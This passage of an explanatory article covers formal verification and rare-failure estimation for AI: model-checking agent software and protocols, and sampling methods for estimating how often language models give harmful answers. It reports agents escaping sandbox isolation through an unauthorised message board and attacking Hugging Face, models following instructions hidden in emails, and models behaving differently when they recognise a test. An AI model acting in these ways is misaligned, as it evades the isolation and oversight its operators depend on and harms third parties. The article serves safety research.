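| Translation | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 0% | – | – |

The best specification satisfied 92 per cent of the invariants but matched only 15 per cent of the code's actions. The 92 per cent figure means little on its own, because a specification that allows almost nothing to happen also satisfies most safety properties.

Many of the faults were trivial syntax errors that the tools reject at once. GPT-5 and Gemini mixed in the syntax of languages such as Python, and DeepSeek typed mathematical symbols where TLA+ expects keyboard characters. The specifications had more serious trouble with liveness, violating 41.9 per cent of the liveness properties compared with 8.3 per cent of the safety properties. The models often left out a *fairness assumption*, which states that a step that remains possible will eventually happen. Without one, a specification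 allows a thread to hold a lock forever by never taking its next step.

Cheng and colleagues also saw language models imitate well-known TLA+ specifications from their training data and miss details of the system being specified. This is a serious fault if the purpose is to find bugs in the code, because the code may differ from the well-known protocol and contain bugs that the protocol doesn't have.

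The language models in this test date from mid-2025, but scores were also low on two benchmarks from 2026. Both test a somewhat different task, writing TLA+ from a description in ordinary language. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), the strongest model wrote a correct specification 16 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent when it was given the names used in the checker's settings. No open-weight model exceeded 1 per cent. All of them wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. The scores also depend heavily on the grading rules. When the benchmark's developers changed only those rules and regraded the same answers, the share marked correct fell from 10.0 to 1.7 per cent.

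Larger models did not consistently do better in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). With one prompting method, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 14 specifications that passed TLC, while the 70-billion-parameter version wrote none. Models trained for programming had no advantage, and the paper suggests that patterns learned from Python, C and Java interfere with following TLA+'s stricter grammar. The scores for some complex protocols were zero.

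Complete specifications can score low and still give useful results. Cheng and colleagues report that specifications written by language models reproduced known bugs in five systems. Specula, the bug-finding tool from which they took their translation method, is further evidence. An unfaithful specification can still produce a genuine counterexample, and engineers can compare each counterexample with the code. A false alarm wastes their time, but a clean result from such a specification is more dangerous because there is no trace to inspect.

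Howard's team used Amazon Q to compare its new specification with the code that had been running on the day of the outage. According to Kazuya's transcript, some of the differences were only simplifications in the specification, while others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and ran the comparison again, and Amazon Q reported that the problem was gone. Howard called this connection to the running code "game changing" but said that people still had to judge the results. Amazon Q had also helped write the specification, so it could have made the same mistake in both tasks, much as a shared mistake hid a bug in the Core i7.

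Demirbas came across such a misunderstanding when he asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's specification into TLA+. The translation turned all of an Enactor's work into a single indivisible step. No other Enactor could act between the start of an update and the clean-up, so the race couldn't happen and TLC would have found nothing wrong. Demirbas knew about the race and split the step into three. An engineer checking a new system would not have known about it, but could have discovered the mistake from ordinary logs. Whenever one Enactor applied a plan while another was still applying its own, the logs would show an overlap that ChatGPT's version did not allow.

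## Checking the software around AI agents

Language models can help write specifications, and they can also be part of the system that a specification describes. An *AI agent* is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries out that action, and gives the model the result. The model only produces text. Other software reads the text and calls a *tool*, a program that does something outside the model, such as searching a database or sending an email.

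The software around an agent suits model checking because it works in discrete steps, such as granting a permission, recording an approval, calling a tool, retrying after a failure or passing on a message. When agents and people share files or records, these steps can interleave, and the time the AI model takes to respond leaves long gaps between them. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) constructs a case in which an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and takes several seconds to draft a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent still books 14 June, acting on outdated information as client A did with its expired lock.

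### A component that can choose any action

Nobody can write down the rules by which a language model picks its next action, so engineers leave them out of the specification. The specification lists the actions the software offers, and the model may take any of them at any time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls a model in this role a "non-deterministic oracle". In PlusCal, an engineer writes such a choice with `either` and `or`. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that TLC then checks both branches, even if a particular model would almost always take the same one.

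Suppose a customer-service agent can look up an order, request a refund or pay a refund, and the software allows a payment only after a person has approved the request. For each refund, the software only has to record whether there is no request, an open request, an approved request or a completed payment, however many actions the agent attempts. The specification can omit the conversation and the language model's billions of parameters because they affect only which action the agent attempts, and TLC tries every possible action.

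If TLC finds no trace in which the agent pays an unapproved refund, the property holds for any language model used in this software, even one that misunderstands the customer or follows instructions hidden in an email. The search has already covered every trace that a real model can produce. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor for much the same reason. The guarantee requires the real software to offer only the actions in the specification.

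Because the agent is free to take any action, some counterexamples are unrealistic. TLC might report that an agent places an order, cancels it and places it again until the warehouse's queue overflows. An engineer can limit the number of orders in the software, or assume that no model would behave like this. The assumption takes less work, but the result no longer holds for every model. The assumption is also hard to judge, since a model that normally behaves sensibly may do something very odd after reading a malicious web page.

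Liveness properties are harder to check. An unrestricted model can look up the same order forever, so TLC can't show that the customer eventually gets the refund. Xia and colleagues do not check liveness, because a reviewing agent may have good reasons to keep rejecting a draft.

Model checking also does not cover harm done through permitted actions. An agent with permission to send emails can send a false one, and the specification treats all emails alike. How often an agent would do this depends on its trained model, which has to be examined with other kinds of search.

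### Approving one plan and executing another

Two agents and a person share a file containing a plan. The person opens the plan and approves it, which sets an "approved" mark. Agent A checks for the mark and then executes whatever the file contains. Agent B may edit the file at any time. To keep the example small, each step happens at most once. The property is that A executes only text the person saw and approved. The following trace violates it.

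1. The person opens the plan and sees text 1.
2. The person approves it.
3. B edits the plan, and the file now contains text 2.
4. A checks for the mark and finds it.
5. A executes text 2.

This is a design bug, because both agents followed their rules. B may even have improved the plan. Only one of the specification's 15 reachable states violates the property, but B's edit can lead to it from three points in the sequence. TLC prints a trace for only one of these paths, so an engineer may fix that one and miss the others.

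Having every edit remove the mark would stop the trace above, since A would find no approval at step 4, but B could still cause A to execute unapproved text in two ways. B can edit the plan while the person is still reading it, before there is a mark to remove, so that the person approves text 1 while the file contains text 2. B can also edit the file between A's check and the execution. A more reliable repair is to store, with the approval, the exact text that the person saw, and have A execute that copy instead of the file.

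| When B edits the plan | Original design | Edits remove the mark | Approval stores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person opens it | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Between opening and approval | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Between approval and A's check | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Between A's check and execution | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| After execution | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The stored copy works for any number of edits and agents, because A executes only stored texts and the software stores only what the person saw. But the person has to see the text itself, not an agent's summary. Even if the plan is unchanged, something it refers to may have changed, such as a script for A to run.

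*Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the security term "time-of-check to time-of-use" for faults of this kind in agents. One of its prompts is for rewording risky requests with a language model, so that "check whether user Y has permissions, then delete their folder" becomes an instruction to delete the folder only if the user has permission at the moment of deletion. This may help, but it would not remove the counterexample, since an unrestricted model can ignore instructions.

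Other designs put the protection in the software. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the tool's name and all its parameters when it asks for approval, and later resumes from that saved copy. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced cases in existing agent frameworks where a different operation replaced the approved one, and that several designs now tie an approval to the exact content.

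A second property is that each approval leads to at most one execution, even after a retry. If A executes the plan and crashes before recording that it did, it may execute the same approved text again after a restart. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval valid for one use and marks it as used before the action takes place. A crash between those two steps can leave an approved action undone, which is usually better than repeating an action such as a payment.

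Checking each part of an approval separately is not enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives an example in which approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and approval 4 covers version 8. Someone then revokes approval 4. A program that checks whether approval 3 is still valid and whether version 8 is current finds that both are true, although no valid approval covers version 8.

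### Deadlocks that came back at runtime

Most published work on agents consists of demonstrations. Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 design the coordination rules for 48 invented tasks, such as building software or running a laboratory, in which up to seven agents shared resources and exchanged messages. TLC rejected 18 of the designs. Claude used the counterexamples to revise them, and all 48 passed after at most four repairs each.

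Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In one recurring pattern, a coordinating agent stops after receiving a fixed number of messages. If another agent resends its message after a failed tool call, the coordinating agent is no longer running to read the extra one. TLC found these faults in designs that the language model had just written, not in existing software.

The researchers also ran 15 of the tasks in simulation, with and without TLC's corrections. With the corrections, the share of runs that ended in deadlock, or in endless activity without progress, fell from 31.1 to 14.1 per cent. TLC had ruled out deadlock in the corrected designs, but the agents received each design only as instructions in a prompt. The software around them limited which messages they could send and which locks they could take, but did not enforce the order of the steps. Xia and colleagues attribute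 the deadlocks that remained in their main experiment to agents that did not follow this order. Their specification allowed the model any option at the marked choices but assumed that it followed the design everywhere else.

In the main experiment, a version with stricter enforcement, in which a central program handled all locks and messages, reduced such failures from 8.8 to 4.5 per cent of runs. But the share of runs that met every objective also fell, from 81.5 to 44.7 per cent, because this version could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

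### Missing rules in agent protocols

Agents increasingly communicate through public protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them delegate tasks to one another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025) described the formal verification of MCP as largely an open problem.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, translated the texts of five such protocols into TLA+ and applied 11 security checks to each. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply or were outside the study's scope. TLC searched small instances to a depth of at most 12 operations. In one MCP trace, a session's credential, the digital proof of the right to connect, stays valid after the session closes. In an A2A trace, an agent given a limited permission passes on a broader one.

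Neither trace breaks a rule, because MCP only recommends limiting the lifetime of credentials and A2A doesn't define how far an agent may delegate. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify both as gaps, and use "violation" only for failures of a mandatory requirement. They found one violation in the official software library, which doesn't sanitise tool output even though MCP requires servers to do so.

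When a rule is missing, a short counterexample is almost inevitable, and a reader with the same 11 checks might have noticed the gap without TLC. The checker adds a concrete trace, which Zheng and colleagues could replay on real software. They report that their tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, but a separate table in the paper marks 20 faults as present in both specification and software, so the exact number is uncertain. Some confirmations show only that a library lacks a function, such as one for revoking a credential, and not that anything went wrong in use.

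A protocol can pass its own checks and still fail when its output becomes another protocol's trusted input. In checks of eight protocol pairings, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. Zheng and colleagues tested only two of the pairings in software. *AgentRFC* (2026) reports 33 failures from a very similar set of 11 checks on five protocols, so the two totals overlap and can't simply be added.

*A2ABreak* (2026) took a different approach to A2A, using a language model to help turn 929 statements from the protocol's text into a description with 37 states and 76 transitions. It reports 11 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit even if all the software followed the protocol correctly, which makes them design bugs. Expert reviewers upheld about three-quarters of the tool's reports.

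Some designers have checked only their own new systems. *Pramana* (2026) reports no violations in 38,563 states of a protocol for verifying agents' claims. *Anumati* (2026) checks a protocol in which an agent must renew its consent when another agent's capabilities change. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), five invariants hold in all 273 states of an agent's control logic, and the checker catches five versions that the designers broke on purpose. Catching the broken versions shows that the checks can detect errors, but clean results on small specifications are weak evidence of how many bugs the method would find elsewhere.

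### Bugs in working agent software

Khan specified four kinds of concurrency error in TLA+, and TLC produced a trace of each error with two agents and at most four operations. Khan then reproduced a related bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrites another. The project already had an open report of this bug, so TLC did not discover it. Khan also showed that a component of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, could apply the effects of tools in the wrong order.

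Khan's guarantees apply only to language models that always give the same output for the same input. Locking the shared data to prevent conflicts increased the use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to as much as 2.3 times the normal amount. A lighter method, which detects conflicts when an agent tries to save its work, added about 8 per cent on one workload.

The best evidence of unknown bugs in existing agent software comes from a faster kind of search. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and identified 783 faults in how developers had connected the steps of their agents, such as overwritten data and misplaced requests for human confirmation. Their tool, APSIS, converts a program into a graph of its steps and compares it with a catalogue of faulty patterns. It takes less than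 a second per program and found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows.

One of their examples is based on an incident in which a single run cost $47,000. An analysing agent passes its work to a verifying agent, which always sends it back, and the graph has no way out of the loop. One can see this without searching through interleavings. APSIS found 84 per cent of a set of known bugs, and 91 per cent of its reports were correct. It can find only the patterns in its catalogue, whereas a model checker can find an unfamiliar sequence of events that violates a stated property.

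Pattern matching also avoids much of the work of writing specifications. *Agentproof* (2026) describes another tool that extracts the graph automatically and notes that general model checkers such as Spin require someone to translate the agent's workflow by hand.

### Permission rules in Cedar

AWS has put formal verification of agents' permissions into one of its products. Cedar, which AWS introduced in 2023, is a language for writing rules about who may do what. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to use Cedar to control agents' tool calls since 3 March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the customer's rules and blocks any call that a rule forbids or that no rule permits.

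Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so there are no interleavings for a model checker to search. A program called Cedar Analysis instead turns the rules into formulas and reasons about all possible requests at once, much as symbolic simulation covers all inputs to a circuit. It can detect a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", or one that permits everything because it accepts orders of at least 100 items as well as orders of fewer than 100.

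AWS gives a less obvious example. A rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the gateway used to block, now gets the discount.

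The analysis cannot detect a rule that is consistent with the others but differs from what the company intended, such as a refund limit typed as $5,000 instead of $500. Customers can also describe their rules in ordinary English and have a language model translate them, which can introduce similar mistakes. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a limit of $500 does not stop an agent from paying a hundred refunds of $499 unless other software supplies a running total with each request.

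The gateway also depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. In AWS's discount example, the customer's status comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the order size comes from the model's tool call. Cedar can reject an order size outside the permitted range, but it can't verify that a size within the range is correct.

AWS also checked the implementation of the Cedar language. Brooker and Desai report that engineers wrote a version of Cedar in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof support, and proved that it satisfied several security properties. The proofs do not cover the Rust version that customers use, but the engineers test it by comparing its decisions with those of the Dafny version.

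In its account of the product, AWS gives no figures for how many agents the product controls or how many harmful calls it has blocked. AWS states that the rules apply only to tool calls that pass through the gateway. They do not control calls that an agent makes to a tool by another route.

### The message board outside the specification

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had placed in separate *sandboxes*, closed environments meant to keep them apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

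An engineer specifying this arrangement beforehand would naturally have given each agent its own sandbox and let its actions change only what was inside. Each language model could still choose any of these actions in any order. If the engineer had used TLC to check that no agent ever acts on a message from another, it would have found no violation, however long it searched, because no step in the specification carries a message between sandboxes.

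Treating the model as unrestricted does not help here, because it can still choose only from the actions the engineer has listed. As with cloud systems, a clean result does not cover events the specification leaves out.

TLC would have found a violation in a model with only two agents and one place where both could read and write. The engineer would first have had to recognise that such a place existed, even if nobody had intended it for communication. It is therefore better to test isolation than to assume it, as Intel's engineers did with their own assumptions on the Core i7. A monitor could look for data passing between agents' sandboxes, though it would detect only transfers along the routes it covers.

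## Searching for rare failures inside trained models

Checks on the software around an agent cannot show how often the language model will do harm through permitted actions. To find such failures, researchers have to examine the trained model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights and a fixed procedure for calculating with them.

The industrial successes relied on three conditions: engineers had a design far smaller than the finished system, could write down the property it had to satisfy, and could list what its environment might do. A language model meets none of these conditions fully.

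### Exact weights without a compact design

The specification of DynamoDB's replication protocol took 939 lines. Intel's tools checked the circuit code itself, but engineers could split that code into small pieces and knew what each piece was for. The developers of a language model specify its architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and its training procedure. They can't tell from these how the model will answer a given question, because training adjusts the weights automatically.

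The AWS engineers did not know whether their code matched the design they had checked. Researchers who check a trained model's weights avoid this problem, because the weights are the system that runs. But the checker then has to handle the whole network.

If the software always picks the most probable next token, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt, apart from small rounding effects. Its rare failures therefore depend on the input, as the Pentium divider's did, rather than on the order of events. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of just eight tokens. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof, since Bryant's check of one division step covered about 10⁶³ input combinations. But his check relied on the circuit's regular structure to keep his diagrams small, and nobody has found a comparable structure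 in the weights of a large language model.

Stating the property is a harder problem. Bryant needed one equation and a range for the remainder. A few properties of language models are equally precise, such as never outputting a certain token or calling a certain tool. But nobody has a formula for "does not help with fraud", so researchers usually have another model judge the answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that this can make a vague property formal. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its reply with "YES" when asked whether the code has bugs. The property is then exact, but it describes GPT-4's verdict, not the code itself, and a wrong verdict would mislead the search just as wrong properties did on the Core i7.

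Defining the environment as "any sequence of tokens" leaves nothing out, but it isn't useful because it includes prompts that ask the model to repeat a forbidden sentence, so many properties would fail immediately. Intel's engineers had a similar problem when they started a circuit from an unknown state, and they used invariants to exclude the impossible cases. No such rule separates the prompts that people will send from those they won't. Researchers therefore settle for less, either proving a property for all inputs in a small region or estimating how often it fails for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

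### What clean tests allow

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model many times and count. If every trial fails independently with probability *p*, then *N* trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *N* clean trials:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in 100 million uses |
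|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't show that. Even 300 million trials would almost certainly have missed the Pentium 4's multiplier bug, which affected one random multiplication in 5 × 10²⁰. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble actual use.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single trial can miss. They gave five small, openly available language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safety training. Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce many different answers. For each request, the researchers compared the single answer made up of the most probable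 tokens with 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes could inflate the totals. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer through judging errors alone. Its error rate must have been lower than that for Phi-4 and Olmo, whose totals are far lower, but the table doesn't show what it was for the other three models.

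### Proving a property for a region of inputs

Neural-network verification proves, without sampling, that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel. The tools calculate limits on what each part of the network can output and use them to calculate the limits for the next part.

A very small network shows the method. It has one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

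*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(−*x*), output = *a* + *b*.

The property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Taken separately, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but this range doesn't prove it because the calculation ignores that *a* and *b* can't both be positive.

One remedy is to split the region, a technique called *branch and bound*. When *x* is at least 0, *b* is 0 and the output is at most 1. When *x* is at most 0, *a* is 0 and the output is again at most 1, so two cases cover infinitely many values of *x*. The other remedy is to use limits that depend on *x*. Over the whole region, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds these limits, *x* cancels out and leaves 1, so the tool doesn't need to split the region.

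The most successful tools combine the two by calculating limits of this kind on graphics processors and splitting the region only where the limits are too loose. But each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is another instance of state explosion.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the progress of neural network verification tools.

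| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that can vary | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Classify sentences |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Classify small images |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Classify photographs |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 per cent) in the main part of the competition. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Participants proposed and voted on the benchmarks, and each problem had a time limit, so the percentage can't be applied to other networks.

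Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions. The benchmark therefore uses vision transformers with only two or three layers and replaces one standard component with one that is easier to verify.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to the harms that people worry about in chatbots. It covers tasks such as detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the points for several rewordings, and the tools must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, and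 another rewording of the same sentence could fall outside the box.

Researchers have begun to apply related methods to complete language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, examines whether small changes in the numbers that represent a prompt can change the next token produced by GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. For changes of up to 0.002, it reports a success rate of 40 per cent over 50 samples. The method multiplies an estimate by a safety factor of two, which removed the wrong results in the tests. A factor chosen this way is weaker than a proof, and changes this small may well never turn the prompt into a different sentence.

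Most of these results concern stability. If a network misclassifies the original photograph, a proof that nearby images get the same label only shows that it misclassifies them too. Training networks to be stable over larger regions also makes them less accurate. One image classifier design in the competition got 83.5 per cent of ordinary images right when trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and 57.2 per cent when trained for changes of up to 8.

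The tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and a tool with a late programming error did so 955 times. Ladner and colleagues also note that many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. A running network can therefore violate a property that was proved, if its output is close to the property's limit. Ladner and colleagues would like the tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check.

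### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model produces a particular output, rather than trying to cover every input. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and type of prompt, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The methods they compared could run it only 65,536 times.

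With so few runs, ordinary sampling has about a 6 per cent chance of producing a one-in-a-million output even once. Its estimate is usually zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million causes a failure. A researcher finds a distribution in which each failing prompt is 100,000 times as likely, so one prompt in ten causes a failure. A sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is (100 / 100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

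The method works only if the new distribution includes all the important ways to fail. If half of the original failures come from a kind of prompt that the new distribution almost never produces, the estimate will usually be half the true value, with no warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A model checker avoids it when searching a small instance exhaustively.

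Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate probabilities without finding a failing prompt. They recorded the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce its output. They split each set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

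A hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length code, shows why such a method is useful. Finding an input that produces a given 256-bit code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate at one in 2²⁵⁶. A language model might likewise have failures that can be predicted from its activations even though no search for prompts can find them.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than the activation-based methods, and both were better than ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

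Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that doesn't need this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failing prompt and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's main activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu added a method that works in stages, each time keeping the activations closest to producing the target token and making varied copies of them. If one in ten survives each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

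Their method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The method that overestimated did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. A safety team might accept that bias, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

All these experiments involve predicting a single token from artificial prompts, in models far smaller than the ones people use. A harmful plan takes many tokens, and a developer could block a single forbidden one. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, reports a method for simple, untrained networks with random weights that needs no samples and is much more efficient than sampling.

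Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will give a complete harmful answer to a given request. They calculate the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. On their benchmarks, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

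The comparison becomes weak for probabilities of about one in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues took their reference values from 10,000 ordinary answers. If the true probability of a harmful answer were one in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain none about 37 per cent of the time. So the experiment can't show that the method is accurate for much rarer answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps the original model and, as it writes, puts more of the sampling effort into partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the rare event.

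### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In deployment, most of the risk may come from a few requests that no tester tried.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst of these requests would be. For each test prompt, they measured the probability *p* that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They looked at how the highest *p* rises with the number of prompts. If −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, a few small samples are enough to extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. Here is an invented example in which −log *p* halves each time.

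| Prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt | *p* for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Testing 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably turn up nothing here, but someone who sent 100,000 prompts would likely find one that works about one time in ten. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They expect it because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

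They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and a version of each from before its final training. To save computing, most experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, not whether a freely written answer would be useful. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

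These forecasts are useful for failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next. They can't predict a failure that depends on a trigger missing from the test prompts, just as an engineer can't tell from 900 ordinary requests that a counter will overflow after 4.3 billion. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. An attacker who looks at the model's refusals and tries something new breaks this assumption.

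### Automated audits and recognised tests

Auditing tools such as *Petri*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, look for failures in longer interactions. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an AI agent acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and the tools over many turns. Petri then scores the conversation and summarises what the model did. Researchers can try a new idea about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of work.

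A worrying conversation is something like a counterexample, because a person can read it and decide whether the same thing could happen in use. But Petri has no list of all the situations that could occur, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't show how much it missed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, which widens the search but doesn't make it exhaustive. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic passed development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, which makes the tool less dependent on a company whose models it tests.

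A language model may also respond differently in tests than in use, because a prompt can contain clues that it is part of a test. The Pentium's divider gave the same answers in a laboratory as in a customer's computer. Suppose a model fails in one real conversation in 1,000 but never when the prompt contains such clues. If every test prompt contains them, all 10,000 trials will pass, and the 3/*N* rule will give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent, less than a third of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would push the bound even further below the true rate.

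Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Further training can therefore make a test less reliable even if nobody changes the test. But the result comes from a single run, and the increase alone doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

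Version 2.0 of Petri includes measures to make its scenarios more realistic. Wu and Hilton instead suggest choosing a distribution of prompts so broad that it gives some probability to anything the model might encounter in use, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action. They warn that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model would meet it by accident on strange prompts. A proof for a whole region of inputs avoids the problem of awareness, since it covers every input in the region, whether or not it looks like a test. So far, these proofs cover regions too small to help much with language models.

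### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to build AI systems that meet the three conditions from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes using a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this direction under the name Safeguarded AI.

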